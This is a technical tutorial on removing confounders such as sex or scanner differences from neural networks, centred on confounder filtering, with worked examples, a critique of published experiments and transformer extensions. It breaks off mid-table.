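# Removing a confounding variable from a neural network by predicting it: confounder filtering and adversarial training

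## Confounders in neural networks and what to settle before removing one

A confounder is a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlated, even when neither affects the other. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) gives the example of age, which raises the risk of both deafness and bladder cancer. A statistician who left age out of the analysis could mistake the link between the two conditions for a clinical finding.

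Neural networks have the same problem. Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, trained a network to tell the brain scans of 122 people with HIV from those of 223 healthy controls. The patients were 51 years old on average and the controls 45, and brains change with age. The network partly learned to detect older brains, so on a test group in which patients and controls had the same spread of ages, it identified 66% of the older patients but only 36% of the younger ones.

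Statisticians usually deal with a confounder by matching (comparing patients only with controls of the same age) or by regression, which estimates how each measurement varies with age and subtracts that part. According to Zhao and colleagues, neither suits deep networks well. Matching discards cases needed for training, and regression works on measurements fixed beforehand, whereas a network learns its own during training. Newer methods train a second predictor to predict the confounder and use it to find what to remove. Confounder filtering sets to zero the weights that change most when the network learns to predict the confounder. Adversarial training changes the network until the second predictor can no longer predict the confounder. Both methods will remove whatever variable the user names, even a useful one, so the user has to decide beforehand which variable to remove and what counts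 as removing it.

### How training builds a confounder into a network

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every point in a scan, and passes them through layers that multiply, add and rescale them. The multipliers are the network's weights, and there may be millions of them. The network can be divided into two parts. The lower part, the encoder, turns the input into a much shorter list of numbers called the representation. The top layer or layers, the head, turn the representation into a prediction, such as a probability of 0.8 that the patient has the disease. One encoder can serve several heads. For example, in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) put chest X-rays through a single encoder and had one head predict fluid around the lungs and another the patient's sex.

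The weights typically start as random numbers, and training adjusts them using examples with known answers and a loss, which is a single number that measures how wrong the predictions are. For yes-or-no questions, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer, averaged over the examples. Training uses calculus to find the slope of the loss for every weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The full list of slopes is the gradient. Training then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, recalculates the slopes, and repeats this many thousands of times. The slopes for the encoder's weights depend on how the head uses the representation, so the encoder gradually learns to produce representations that the head can use.

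Suppose a training set has 500 women and 500 men, and 400 of the women (80%) and 100 of the men (20%) have some disease. The encoder already produces a number s that is +1 for a female body and −1 for a male one. The head multiplies s by a weight w and gives the probability of disease as 1/(1 + e^(−ws)). When w is zero, everyone gets 0.5. Raising w would improve the prediction for the 400 diseased women and the 400 healthy men, and worsen it for the other 200 people. Each person has equal influence on w when w is zero, so the 800 outweigh the 200 and w rises. It keeps rising until women get 0.8 and men get 0.2, which reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.50. If the disease had been equally common in both sexes, the effects on w would have cancelled and w would have stayed at zero.

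This procedure does not mark s as the wrong kind of feature. A feature can correlate with the target because it causes the target, because the target causes it, or because the two share a cause. As Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature salience*, a model can exploit all three equally well and cannot distinguish them.

A network that relies on a feature with no proper part in the task has learned a shortcut. It often uses the shortcut even when the scan shows real signs of the disease. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, explains that the shortcut may be simpler to learn or the relevant features may be noisier. The example shows how noise can have this effect. Suppose the visible signs are correct for 70% of people of either sex. Out of every 100 women, 24 are then ill without showing the signs and 14 are healthy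 without showing them, so a woman without the signs is still more likely to be ill than healthy. Similarly, a man with the signs is still more likely to be healthy. The most accurate rule on this training set therefore uses sex alone. According to the survey, large networks may add to the problem by memorising the exceptions (here the 100 healthy women and 100 diseased men) instead of learning from them.

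### When the pattern changes

A classifier that uses the scan only to identify sex, and labels every woman diseased and every man healthy, is right 80% of the time on these data. The table compares it, in the training population and two others, with a classifier that uses only the 70%-reliable signs.

| Population | Women with the disease | Men with the disease | Ratio α | Sex-only classifier right | Signs-only classifier right |
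|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% | 70% |
| Equal rates | 50% | 50% | 1 | 50% | 70% |
| Reversed | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 20% | 70% |

(The 50% in the middle row would hold for any shared rate, because whatever the sex-only classifier gains among women it loses among men.)

The ratio α comes from work on text classifiers. In *When Prompts Interact*, Sheng, Tan and colleagues (2026) calculate it by dividing the rate of positive cases in one group by the rate in the other. They use the term "confounding shift" when the relationship between the target and the confounder differs between training and use. They train at a ratio of 5 or 0.2, then test at ratios that include the reciprocal. If half of all cases are positive, a ratio of 5 means rates of 83% and 17%, so their training data are slightly more lopsided than the example here.

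*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) splits a prediction from irrelevant features into two factors: how well those features reveal the confounder, and how common the target is for each value of the confounder. The shortcut fails in the reversed population because the second factor changes. If the sex cues in a scan make it 95% likely that the patient is a woman, the training disease rates of 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men imply a probability of disease of 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77. In the reversed population, the cues reveal sex equally well, but the two rates are swapped, so the same calculation gives 0.23.

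Plain accuracy, the share of correct answers, can flatter a classifier when one class is much larger than the other, and studies in this field often report something else:

- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that the classifier gets right.
- **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.
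- **AUPRC** (area under the precision-recall curve) averages, over all thresholds for calling a case positive, the share of flagged cases that really are positive, and guessing scores the overall rate of positives.

Zhao and colleagues chose balanced accuracy as the measure for their HIV study. Labeling every participant healthy would have been correct for 65% of them but would have scored 50% in balanced accuracy.

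Clark and colleagues tested a close version of the 80/20 example on real photographs. They stamped a translucent watermark on 80% of 4,800 dog pictures and 20% of 4,800 cat pictures, then trained networks to tell the animals apart. On new pictures with the same pattern, the AUROC was 0.92. It fell to 0.79 when half of each kind carried the watermark, and to 0.86 when none did. Networks trained on the half-and-half pictures scored about 0.89 on all three sets. In a second experiment, the networks had to tell animals from vehicles, and the target was tied to the brightness of the whole image. The AUROC fell further there, from 0.97 to 0.64. In both experiments, the networks relied on the shortcut enough to do worse than networks trained without that shortcut, but they also used other features, since otherwise their AUROC would have fallen to 0.5 once the shortcut stopped being informative.

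### Confounders, mediators and accidents of one dataset

With arrows running from causes to effects, the 80/20 example looks like this:

scan ← sex → disease

The disease also affects the scan, and a diagnostic classifier should use that effect. For a network, a confounder is a variable c that affects both the input x and the target y, creating an association between them that the network should not rely on.

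A mediator is a variable on the causal path between a cause and its effect. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues, 2026) discusses the prediction of alcohol misuse from brain scans, where the difference between a confounder and a mediator matters. Misuse is correlated with sex for social and behavioural reasons, and sex is visible in the scan, so a network gives a higher probability of misuse to any male-looking brain. This is confounding. But if sex also shapes the brain in ways that raise the risk of misuse, brain structure would be a mediator, and some of the sex differences visible in the scan would be part of a real mechanism. A method that removes everything associated with sex would remove that information too.

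Other attributes are associated with the target only because of how the data was collected. Even if sex had no influence on the disease, a study could produce the 80/20 figures by recruiting its patients at a women's clinic and its healthy volunteers at a men's sports club. The causal graph would then have no arrow from sex to disease, but the table of cases would look the same. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes how selection can create such an association. If the chance of entering a dataset depends on two variables, they can become associated inside the dataset even though they are unrelated outside it.

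Much of the literature ignores these distinctions. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* finds that researchers use "shortcut", "spurious correlation", "Clever Hans behaviour" and "confounder" for the same problem. Most machine-learning papers that say "confounder" do not mean it causally, and the survey suggests "shortcut" instead. Müller and Berens, for example, use "confounder" loosely. In one of their datasets, the target is whether a handwritten digit is below five, and the "confounder" is whether the strokes are thick or thin, which does not affect the number somebody chose to write. The removal methods run the same way whatever the source of the association, but whether removal is a good idea depends on that source, so a user needs to know it.

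### Marginal and conditional independence

"The network should not use sex" can mean two things. Marginal independence means that the representation contains no information about the confounder across the whole population, so nobody could guess a patient's sex from it better than by chance. Conditional independence means that the representation contains no information about the confounder among cases with the same target value, so it doesn't reveal sex among the diseased or among the healthy. If a representation meets either condition, every prediction that a head computes from it does too. Fairness researchers apply the same two conditions to predictions, and call the first independence or demographic parity and the second separation or equalized odds (*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, 2026).

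The table below compares four classifiers on the 500 women and 500 men. Each cell gives the share of women, then the share of men, that the classifier labels as diseased.

| Classifier | Everyone | The diseased only | The healthy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 80% / 20% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Sex only | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Signs only, 70% reliable | 62% / 38% | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% |
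| Coin toss | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |

Marginal independence requires the two figures in the "everyone" column to match, while conditional independence requires a match in each of the other two columns. The perfect classifier meets the second condition but not the first, because more women are ill. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised this as an objection to demographic parity in lending. If default rates differ between groups, even a lender who could predict every default would not be allowed to act on those predictions. The objection also applies to representations. In the 80/20 population, someone who knows a patient's true diagnosis can guess the patient's sex correctly 80% of the time. A representation good enough for perfect diagnosis therefore can't be marginally independent of sex, and requiring that independence must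 reduce accuracy.

The coin toss passes both tests, so independence alone doesn't make a classifier useful. The signs-only classifier fails the marginal test by a wide margin, 62% against 38%, yet it is the one whose accuracy stayed at 70% in all three populations.

### What to settle first

Whether the network should ignore the attribute at all is a judgement about the task. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, leave it to the analyst: using a film's genre to predict how much a reviewer liked it may be reasonable in one application and not in another. Clark and colleagues add that a shortcut does no harm as long as it is stable. Their example is a genetic disposition that causes both the symptoms of a disease and some visible change in a scan. The change does not cause the symptoms, but it may still be a perfectly good marker for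 them in other groups of patients. Purpose matters as well. A medical researcher who wants to know what the brain itself contributes to alcohol misuse may want to keep the part of sex's influence that runs through the brain, while somebody with a fairness objective may want it gone. (Omitted-variable bias, where a model credits its input with an effect that belongs to the confounder, is a separate problem: Pfeuffer and colleagues show that it can remain even when the predictions no longer correlate with the confounder.)

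Clark and colleagues found that heat maps, a popular tool meant to show which parts of an image drove a prediction, are close to useless for finding suspicious features in a network. Five such methods highlighted the watermark whether or not it had been informative in training, and that difference explained at most 3% of the variation in how much importance the watermark received. Knowledge of how the data came about is a better guide, and Castro and colleagues recommend collecting it before anything else and drawing the causal graph from it.

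The causal graph also determines which kind of independence the predictions should satisfy. To find the direction of the main arrow, Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. A biopsy result would stay the same, so the disease causes the image. A dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious", given by eye, would change, so in that case the image causes the label. Veitch and colleagues derive the independence conditions for a predictor whose answer would not change if only the unwanted attribute were different. Where the target causes the input, as with the biopsy, the predictions must be independent of the attribute conditional on the target. This applies to the 80/20 example, because signs that depend only on the disease give no further information about sex once the diagnosis is known. Where the input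 causes the target and a common cause links the target to the attribute, the predictions must be marginally independent of the attribute. Veitch and colleagues give the example of using a product review's text to predict how many "helpful" votes it will get. If book reviews tend to be more cheerful and to get more helpful votes than other reviews, cheerfulness will predict votes without causing them. If selection produced the link instead, conditional independence is again the right condition, provided the association is purely spurious.

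The two conditions are generally incompatible, and enforcing the wrong one may not help or may discard more information than necessary. Even the right one is necessary but not sufficient, because it constrains averages over groups, and a predictor can satisfy it while still changing its answer for some individuals.

The available labels are a more practical constraint. Checking conditional independence requires people with both sex and diagnosis recorded, because it compares women with men among the diseased and again among the healthy. Scans labelled only for sex are enough to check marginal independence. The conditional comparison also relies on smaller groups, here the 100 healthy women and the 100 diseased men, and a rarer disease would leave even fewer diseased men. Tan and colleagues assume that the confounder is recorded during training and validation (the stage at which developers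 choose settings) but missing once the model is in use, which fairly describes most applications. If the confounder is entirely hidden and no recorded variable can serve as a proxy, they regard the shift as mathematically impossible to identify.

Whether to remove a confounder also depends on the population the model will serve. Suppose the disease rate there is p among women and 1 − p among men. The sex-only classifier will be right in a share p of cases and the signs-only classifier in 70%, so dropping sex improves accuracy only where p is below 0.7. A hospital that expects its patients to resemble the training set would lose ten points of accuracy by removing the confounder. Often, though, the training set is unrepresentative. Castro and colleagues mention skin-cancer data with biopsy labels, which leave out every mole that looked too harmless to biopsy. Tan and colleagues describe a site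 that first supplied clinical notes from patients whom staff had picked out as likely drug users, and later sends notes from all patients. A classifier that has learned to recognise the site's notes will continue to overestimate drug use there. When p is unknown, it is practical to test the model over a wide range of ratios, including the reverse of the training ratio, as Sheng and colleagues do.

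## Filtering out the weights that move when the top layer learns the confounder

Confounder filtering starts from a network already trained on the target. Wang, Wu and Xing (2018) proposed it for medical data in *Removing Confounding Factors Associated Weights in Deep Neural Networks Improves the Prediction*, presented at the Pacific Symposium on Biocomputing in January 2019. One of their motivating examples is a network that diagnoses Hodgkin lymphoma but was trained only on data from young volunteers. The sex ratio among patients differs between age groups, so a network that learned the ratio among young patients could misdiagnose people in other age groups.

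The filter assumes that the weights that change most while the top layer learns to predict sex are also the ones through which sex affects the diagnosis. Its main advantage is convenience, since the user keeps the existing architecture, replaces one layer and trains a second time.

### An earlier method that used noise

Haohan Wang and Eric Xing had already worked on a related method for videos of people giving opinions. In *Select-Additive Learning*, Wang, Meghawat and colleagues (2016) wanted a network to judge from a speaker's words, voice and face whether an opinion was positive or negative. Datasets for this task contain few speakers, so if everyone with glasses happens to dislike the film, the network can learn that glasses mean a bad review. Their training data, a collection of 93 YouTube videos called MOSI with one speaker per video, had this problem. A statistical test strongly rejected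 the hypothesis that sentiment was independent of the speaker (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁹).

Select-Additive Learning adds two phases to ordinary training. In the selection phase, a small network h learns to predict the representation from the speaker's identity alone. With g for the encoder, θ for its weights, z for the speaker's identity and δ for the weights of h, this phase minimises

½(g(x; θ) − h(z; δ))² + λ‖δ‖₁

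The last term is the sum of the absolute values of δ, multiplied by a constant λ. It pushes many of h's weights to zero, so that h reproduces only the parts of the representation that identity predicts well. In the addition phase, the head learns the target again from a noisy representation:

g(x; θ) + h(z; δ) ∘ ε

Here ε is a list of random numbers and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so the entries that h picked out get the most noise. A head that relied on those entries would make errors, so training makes it rely more on the others.

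After training on 62 MOSI speakers, the method raised accuracy from 71.5% to 73.0% on the other 31, from 61.1% to 66.7% on a second YouTube collection, and from 53.1% to 57.4% on a Spanish one. Wang, Meghawat and colleagues also measured how clearly the representation separated the speakers, by dividing the distance between speakers by the spread within each speaker. This ratio rose by 3% to 13%, depending on whether the network used words, voice or face, so the speakers became slightly easier to tell apart. The same ratio for positive and negative opinions rose by 15% to 72%.

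### The procedure step by step

Confounder filtering reverses the direction of prediction by predicting the confounder from the representation, and it uses zeros instead of noise. In the formulas below, f is the head, φ denotes its weights, L is the loss, and "argmin" means the weights that minimize the loss.

1. Train the whole network on the target y in the usual way: (θ̂, φ̂) = argmin over θ and φ of L(y, f(g(x; θ); φ)).
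2. Replace the top layer with a confounder predictor.
3. Keep the encoder's weights fixed at θ̂ and train the head on the confounder c: φ̃ = argmin over φ of L(c, f(g(x; θ̂); φ)).
4. Give every head weight a score, which is the average absolute size of its changes over the n updates in step 3: πᵢ = (1/n) Σₜ |Δφᵢ,ₜ|.
5. Choose a threshold τ and build a mask, with Mᵢ = 0 where πᵢ is above τ and Mᵢ = 1 elsewhere. Multiply the original head weights by the mask: φ̂′ = φ̂ ⊗ M.

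Wang and colleagues set τ so that the mask removed the weights with the highest 20% to 25% of scores. The final network combines the original encoder with the original head, minus the masked weights. It does not use the weights φ̃ that the head learned in step 3.

Suppose a head has four weights and step 3 takes three updates.

| Weight | Value after step 1 | Changes in step 3 | Score | Mask | Final value |
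|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | +0.04, −0.01, +0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −0.30, −0.20, −0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | +0.05, +0.05, +0.02 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | +0.10, −0.10, +0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 2.0 |

Filtering out a quarter of the four weights removes only weight 2, so τ can be anything from 0.10 up to just under 0.20. The score adds up movement in both directions, so weight 4, which moved back and forth, scores higher than weight 3, even though weight 4 ends up 0.10 from where it began and weight 3 ends up 0.12 away.

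The procedure has no further training after step 5, so filtering can shift the predictions overall. A patient with feature values 1, 2, 1 and 0.5 had a total of 1.2 − 1.6 + 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.1 before filtering, or a disease probability of 0.75. Removing the second term raises the total to 2.7 and the probability to 0.94. If the second feature is usually around 2, nearly everyone's probability goes up, including that of people whose sex never led to a wrong prediction. Refitting the head's constant term would correct the average.

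### Confounder labels from another dataset

The filter works even when the target and the confounder are recorded for different people. Steps 1 and 3 use separate losses, so step 1 can use scans labeled with a diagnosis and step 3 can use other scans labeled with the confounder, such as the patient's sex. Wang and colleagues did this in their lung experiment. This is a practical advantage over methods that enforce conditional independence, because hospitals often have one kind of label without the other.

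A second dataset can also help separate signs of the disease from signs of sex. In the 80/20 population, where 80% of women and 20% of men have the disease, signs of the disease help to predict sex. A head that learns sex from these patients will therefore use the disease signs, and their weights will move. If the second dataset contains only diseased patients, or has the same disease rate in both sexes, the disease signs don't help to predict sex, so their weights should move less. But the second dataset has to resemble the first. An encoder trained on one hospital's scans may represent sex differently in another hospital's scans, so the weights that move might not be the ones that matter at the first hospital.

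### What the description leaves open

Anyone implementing the filter from the paper has to make several decisions. The text describes weights that training "frequently" updates and calls πᵢ a frequency, but the formula averages the size of the changes. In ordinary training nearly every weight changes at nearly every step, so a plain count would give all four weights in the table the same score, three out of three. The paper also explains a function I(·) that does not appear in the formula. It may be left over from a version that counted only some updates, such as those above a certain size.

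Wang and colleagues also suggest drawing each mask entry at random instead of using the threshold, setting Mᵢ = 1 with probability πᵢ. But an entry of 1 keeps the weight, so this rule would tend to keep the weights that moved most and delete those that moved least. Presumably they meant 1 − πᵢ. Their experiments use the threshold.

The paper's loss for step 3 uses the target label y where the confounder should be, so taken literally, it would train the head on the disease a second time. The surrounding text makes the intention clear, and *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking* (Sheng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) restates the step with the confounder label before extending the filter to transformers.

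The mask must have one entry for each weight in the original top layer, but the confounder predictor's top layer may be a different size. A layer that separates diseased from healthy has the same shape as one that separates women from men. If the layer has two outputs whose probabilities add up to one, ordinary gradient steps change the two weights attached to a feature by equal and opposite amounts, so it doesn't matter which output stands for women. However, a layer that identifies one of ten students has ten outputs, and the scores for its weights have no obvious counterparts in a layer with one or two. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that swapping the top layer can break the one-to-one correspondence between weights, but they give no rule for handling this. One solution is to score and mask a lower layer that both tasks share. Another draft of their paper suggests they did something like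 this in the heart experiment, since it shows the most active weights in a layer well inside the network.

It is also unclear which weights the top layer starts from in step 3. In the overview, a new classifier replaces the top layer, which suggests fresh weights. But in the formal description, the method tracks how the second task updates the "previous trained weights", which suggests that the top layer continues from φ̂. The starting weights can determine which feature the filter removes.

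This example uses the 80/20 population again, with a representation that has two features, each +1 or −1. The first matches the patient's sex in 90% of patients, and the second matches the disease in 95%. Because sex and disease are correlated, the sex feature matches the disease in 74% of patients, and the disease feature matches sex in 77%. The best weight for each feature is the logarithm of its odds of matching the label the head predicts. When the head predicts the disease, the disease feature's best weight is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94.

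| | Sex feature | Disease feature |
|---|---|---|
| Best weight for predicting the disease | 1.05 | 2.94 |
| Best weight for predicting sex | 2.20 | 1.21 |
| Change when step 3 starts at zero | +2.20 | +1.21 |
| Change when step 3 starts from the disease weights | +1.15 | −1.74 |

With a fresh start, the sex feature's weight moves furthest and the filter removes it, as intended. With a continued start, the disease feature's weight moves furthest, because the head has to unlearn most of its reliance on the disease. If the filter removes only one of the two weights, it deletes the disease feature, which is the better predictor, and keeps the sex feature, which is the shortcut. The classifier would then be right 74% of the time on patients like those in training and 26% of the time in the reversed population, where the disease rates of women and men have swapped. The disease feature alone would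 have been right 95% of the time in both.

Wang and colleagues released an implementation in TensorFlow, a software library for neural networks, with an example that adds patterns to small photographs as confounders. Before relying on the formulas, a user should check what that code does on each of these points.

### The effect of feature scale

Even with a fresh start, the score depends on something that has nothing to do with the confounder. Take the logistic head from the 80/20 example, now predicting sex from several features hⱼ with weights wⱼ. The products wⱼhⱼ add up to a total z, and the probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With c equal to 1 for women and 0 for men, the cross-entropy loss for one patient is

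L = −c ln p − (1 − c) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this loss with respect to z is p − c, which is the prediction error. When wⱼ increases by a small amount, z increases by that amount times hⱼ. The slope for the weight is therefore

∂L/∂wⱼ = (p − c) hⱼ

Plain gradient descent moves the weight by this slope times a fixed step size. A weight can therefore move a lot either because its feature is informative about the confounder, so the errors for different patients push it in the same direction, or because the feature has large values.

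Multiplying one feature by ten and dividing its weight by ten leaves their product unchanged for every patient, so the head's predictions stay the same. Suppose the patient is a woman, the prediction is 0.5, the step size is 0.1, and the feature is 0.3 with a weight of 2. The first step raises the weight by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.015. After rescaling, the feature is 3 and the weight is 0.2, so the first step raises the weight by 0.15. That is ten times the original change, and a hundred times as large relative to the weight.

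This can change the mask. In the four-weight table, the first update moved weight 1 by 0.04 and weight 2 by 0.30, so the filter would have removed weight 2 if step 3 had stopped after that update. If the first feature had been on a scale ten times larger, weight 1 would have moved by 0.40 and the filter would have removed it instead, even though the two networks gave every patient the same diagnosis.

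Ordinary training doesn't determine these scales. Many networks use units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten multiplies its output by ten, and dividing its outgoing weights by ten cancels the change. Two training runs could therefore end with the same function at different scales.

Sheng and colleagues normalise the changes within each weight matrix after every batch (the small group of examples used for one update). This can stop a few batches from dominating the average, but dividing all the changes in a matrix by one number doesn't alter their order. Adam, a widely used training rule, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's slopes. This largely removes the effect of scale on the steps, but it also makes the first step about equally large for every weight, whether or not its feature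 carries the confounder. A more direct remedy, which the formulas don't include, is to divide every feature by its standard deviation before step 3, so that all features vary by the same amount.

### Four experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the filter on four medical tasks and compared accuracy with and without it.

| Task | Network | Confounder | Accuracy with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer or healthy lung, from CT scans | Five image classifiers | Contrast agent | Higher for all five |
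| Outlining the heart's right ventricle | U-net, a network that labels every pixel | Patient's identity | 0.9477 to 0.9565 |
| Confused or not, from brain waves (EEG) | Bidirectional LSTM, a network for sequences | Student's identity | 73.3% to 75.0% |
| Brain tumour or healthy brain | The same five designs as for lungs | Sex | Higher for most, lower for VGG19 |

VGG19, the exception in the last row, is one of the deeper image classifiers in the set. Results are mostly better with the filter, but it is hard to tell why from these data.

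In the lung task, the healthy scans came from one public collection and the diseased scans from another. The healthy scans had slices 1.25 mm thick, while the diseased scans had slices 3 to 6 mm thick. A network could therefore separate the two groups by slice thickness, or by any other difference between the collections, without learning what cancer looks like. The contrast agent, a substance that makes some tissues brighter in a scan, was one of these differences. It doesn't cause cancer, so its link to the diagnosis is an accident of how the data were assembled, and it isn't a confounder in the causal sense. Its role in the data is also uncertain, because the paper describes the diseased scans as contrast-enhanced but says that half the series in a processed version of the same collection had no contrast. That processed version supplied the labels for step 3.

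The test scans came from the same two collections, so the networks could still exploit every difference between them. In the 80/20 example, dropping sex lowered accuracy by ten points on patients who resembled the training set. If the filter had removed a cue that separated the two lung collections, accuracy on this test set should have fallen or stayed level. Instead it rose for all five networks. One possible explanation is that the networks had memorised peculiarities of their training images, and deleting a fifth of the top layer reduced their effect, regardless of what those weights encoded. The collection of healthy scans also had 1,310 images from 25 people, and training used 1,290 of them from 20 people, which left only 20 healthy images from five people for the test.

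The brain task has the same flaw. Wang and colleagues used MRA scans, a form of magnetic resonance imaging that shows blood vessels, for the healthy subjects, and they describe the tumour images as CT. They warn that the type of image is itself a confounder and that high accuracy may not mean that the network is usable, but argue that the experiment can still show whether the filter helps in relative terms. Their description of the tumour images seems to be wrong. The collection they cite, *REMBRANDT*, consists of magnetic resonance images taken before surgery, and The Cancer Imaging Archive, which hosts it, lists no other type. The two groups would still differ in the kind of magnetic resonance scan. Half of the 100 healthy subjects were women and half were men, but the paper doesn't give the split among the tumour patients. Sex was very probably a less useful shortcut than image type, which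 may have separated the classes completely.

The heart experiment avoids this problem, since all 243 images came from one dataset of 16 patients. (The paper calls these images CT too, but the project it drew on, *Cardiac MRI Segmentation*, concerns magnetic resonance images.) The difficulty here is the accuracy measure. According to another draft of the paper by Wang and colleagues, the right ventricle takes up only 5% of the pixels. If accuracy means the share of pixels labeled correctly, a program that never marked any ventricle would score about 0.95. The unfiltered network's 0.9477 would then be slightly below that score, and the filtered network's 0.9565 slightly above it. A measure of overlap between the predicted and true outlines would have been more informative.

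For the EEG task, ten students each watched ten video clips, five of them confusing. This makes about 100 recordings, so a gain of 1.7 percentage points is about two recordings. Wang and colleagues took the 73.3% baseline from earlier work by other researchers, so part of the gain could come from differences in how the two groups trained their networks. If the target was whether the clip was one of the confusing ones, every student contributed five recordings of each kind, and identity had no association with the target. Removing identity might still help, because brain waves vary between people, but the experiment would not test the removal of a confounder.

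### The missing controls

Wang and colleagues also tracked eight weights of the top layer over 80 rounds of training. The weights that moved most while the network learned the disease differed from those that moved most while it learned the confounder. They take this to confirm the filter's main assumption, that different weights serve the two tasks. But eight weights is a small sample, and two training runs on the same task could also move different weights if they began from different random values. Training the top layer twice on the disease would have shown how much difference to expect by chance.

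The accuracy results need a similar control. The filter zeroes 20% to 25% of the weights even when the network doesn't use the confounder, because some weights always have the highest scores. A researcher could zero the same number of weights at random, repeat this many times and compare the average accuracy with the filter's. If random deletion helped as much, the confounder labels would have contributed nothing. The paper doesn't report this comparison or explain how the threshold was chosen within the range.

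The paper also doesn't compare the filter with adversarial training or with related methods for making networks work across different datasets. Wang and colleagues argue that those methods were not designed for confounders, and that even if the filter did slightly worse, it would still be easier to add to an existing network. The second reason is fair, but a user choosing between the methods would want to know how much accuracy or robustness they would lose by choosing the filter.

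The most important omission from the four experiments is a test of whether filtering removed the confounder. They all measure how well the network predicts the target. None measures whether, among cases with the same diagnosis, its predictions still vary with the contrast agent or the patient's identity or sex, and none tries to predict the confounder from what remains after filtering. Later work on transformers, covered below, does compare error rates between women and men.

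### What stays in the encoder

The filter cannot remove the confounder from the representation because it never changes the encoder. The encoder's weights θ̂ are the same after step 5 as after step 1, so each scan still produces the same list of numbers. If a classifier could predict a patient's sex from that list with 95% accuracy before filtering, it can do so afterwards. (Training such a classifier, called an attacker, is the standard way to check a removal method, and a later section covers it.) The representation therefore comes no closer to marginal or conditional independence from the confounder. At best, the filtered head uses the confounder information less.

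Even the head may keep using the confounder after filtering, because encoders often spread the same information over several features. In the 80/20 example, a head whose only feature was sex learned a weight of 1.39, which gave women a disease probability of 0.8 and men 0.2. Suppose the encoder instead provides eight features, four of them near copies of the sex feature and four uninformative. The head will give each copy a weight of about 0.35, and together the copies will have the same effect as before. A filter that removes a quarter of the eight weights can delete at most two of the copies. The other two still add up to 0.69, so women get a probability of 0.67 and men 0.33. The filter has halved the effect of sex on the head's total, but with a threshold of 0.5 the head still labels every woman diseased and every man healthy.

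Removing a larger share of weights would remove more copies, but also more of the features needed for diagnosis. If a hospital later retrains the head on its own patients, for instance to adjust it to a new scanner, training can restore the deleted weights. If sex and disease are still correlated among those patients, the same gradients that created the shortcut will recreate it from the unchanged representation. The hospital could hold the masked weights at zero during retraining, but the head could then increase its weights on the remaining copies.

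## Extending the filter to every layer of a transformer

The original filter changes only the top layer, so the encoder keeps all its information about the confounder. Sheng and colleagues extended the method to the encoder in a 2025 study of dementia detection. Their classifier estimates the probability that a speaker has dementia, using a transcript of their speech. The confounder is the speaker's gender, which is associated with both the risk of dementia and the way people talk. A network could therefore use typically female or male language as a sign of the disease.

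### The weights in a transformer

The classifier is BERT-base, a language model that had already learned general English from books and Wikipedia. Sheng and colleagues fine-tuned it, meaning they continued its training on the dementia task.

BERT is a transformer, a network that splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The embedding matrix stores a starting list of 768 numbers for each of about 30,000 tokens. Twelve layers then revise these lists, using six large weight matrices each:

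- **Attention** lets each token draw on the others. The matrices W_Q and W_K determine how much it draws on each one, W_V determines what it takes from them, and W_O combines the results.
- **The feed-forward part** processes each token separately. W₁ expands its list to 3,072 numbers and W₂ reduces it to 768 again.

Each layer has about 7 million weights, and the whole network has about 109 million. The classification head has 768 weights per output, so a filter confined to the head can change only a tiny part of the model.

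### The Extended Confounding Filter

The Extended Confounding Filter repeats the original procedure with more and more of the network free to change:

1. Fine-tune the whole network to predict dementia and save a copy.
2. Train the saved network to predict gender, with only the head free to change. This is the original filter.
3. Repeat step 2 with the head and layer 12 free, then with layer 11 free as well, and so on down to the embedding matrix. This takes 14 runs in total.
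4. In each run, score every free weight by the average size of its changes, normalized within its matrix.
5. Return to the saved dementia network and set to zero the 15% of weights with the highest scores in each of those matrices.

The gender training uses only healthy speakers, so that signs of dementia can't help to predict gender.

However, step 2 starts from weights that already predict dementia. A weight can therefore move a lot because the network is unlearning that task, as in the earlier example with two features, and the filter may then delete a useful weight.

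### The Dual Filter

The Dual Filter avoids this problem by fine-tuning two copies of the same pretrained model, one to predict dementia and the other to predict gender. In each copy, it ranks all the weights outside the head by how much they changed and takes the top k%. It then compares the two lists to choose which weights to zero in the dementia copy.

Here is an example with ten weights and k = 40, so each list contains four weights.

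| Weight | Change in dementia copy | Change in gender copy | In which list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Neither |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.03 | Dementia |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.07 | Both |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Neither |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.09 | Both |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Neither |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0.08 | Gender |
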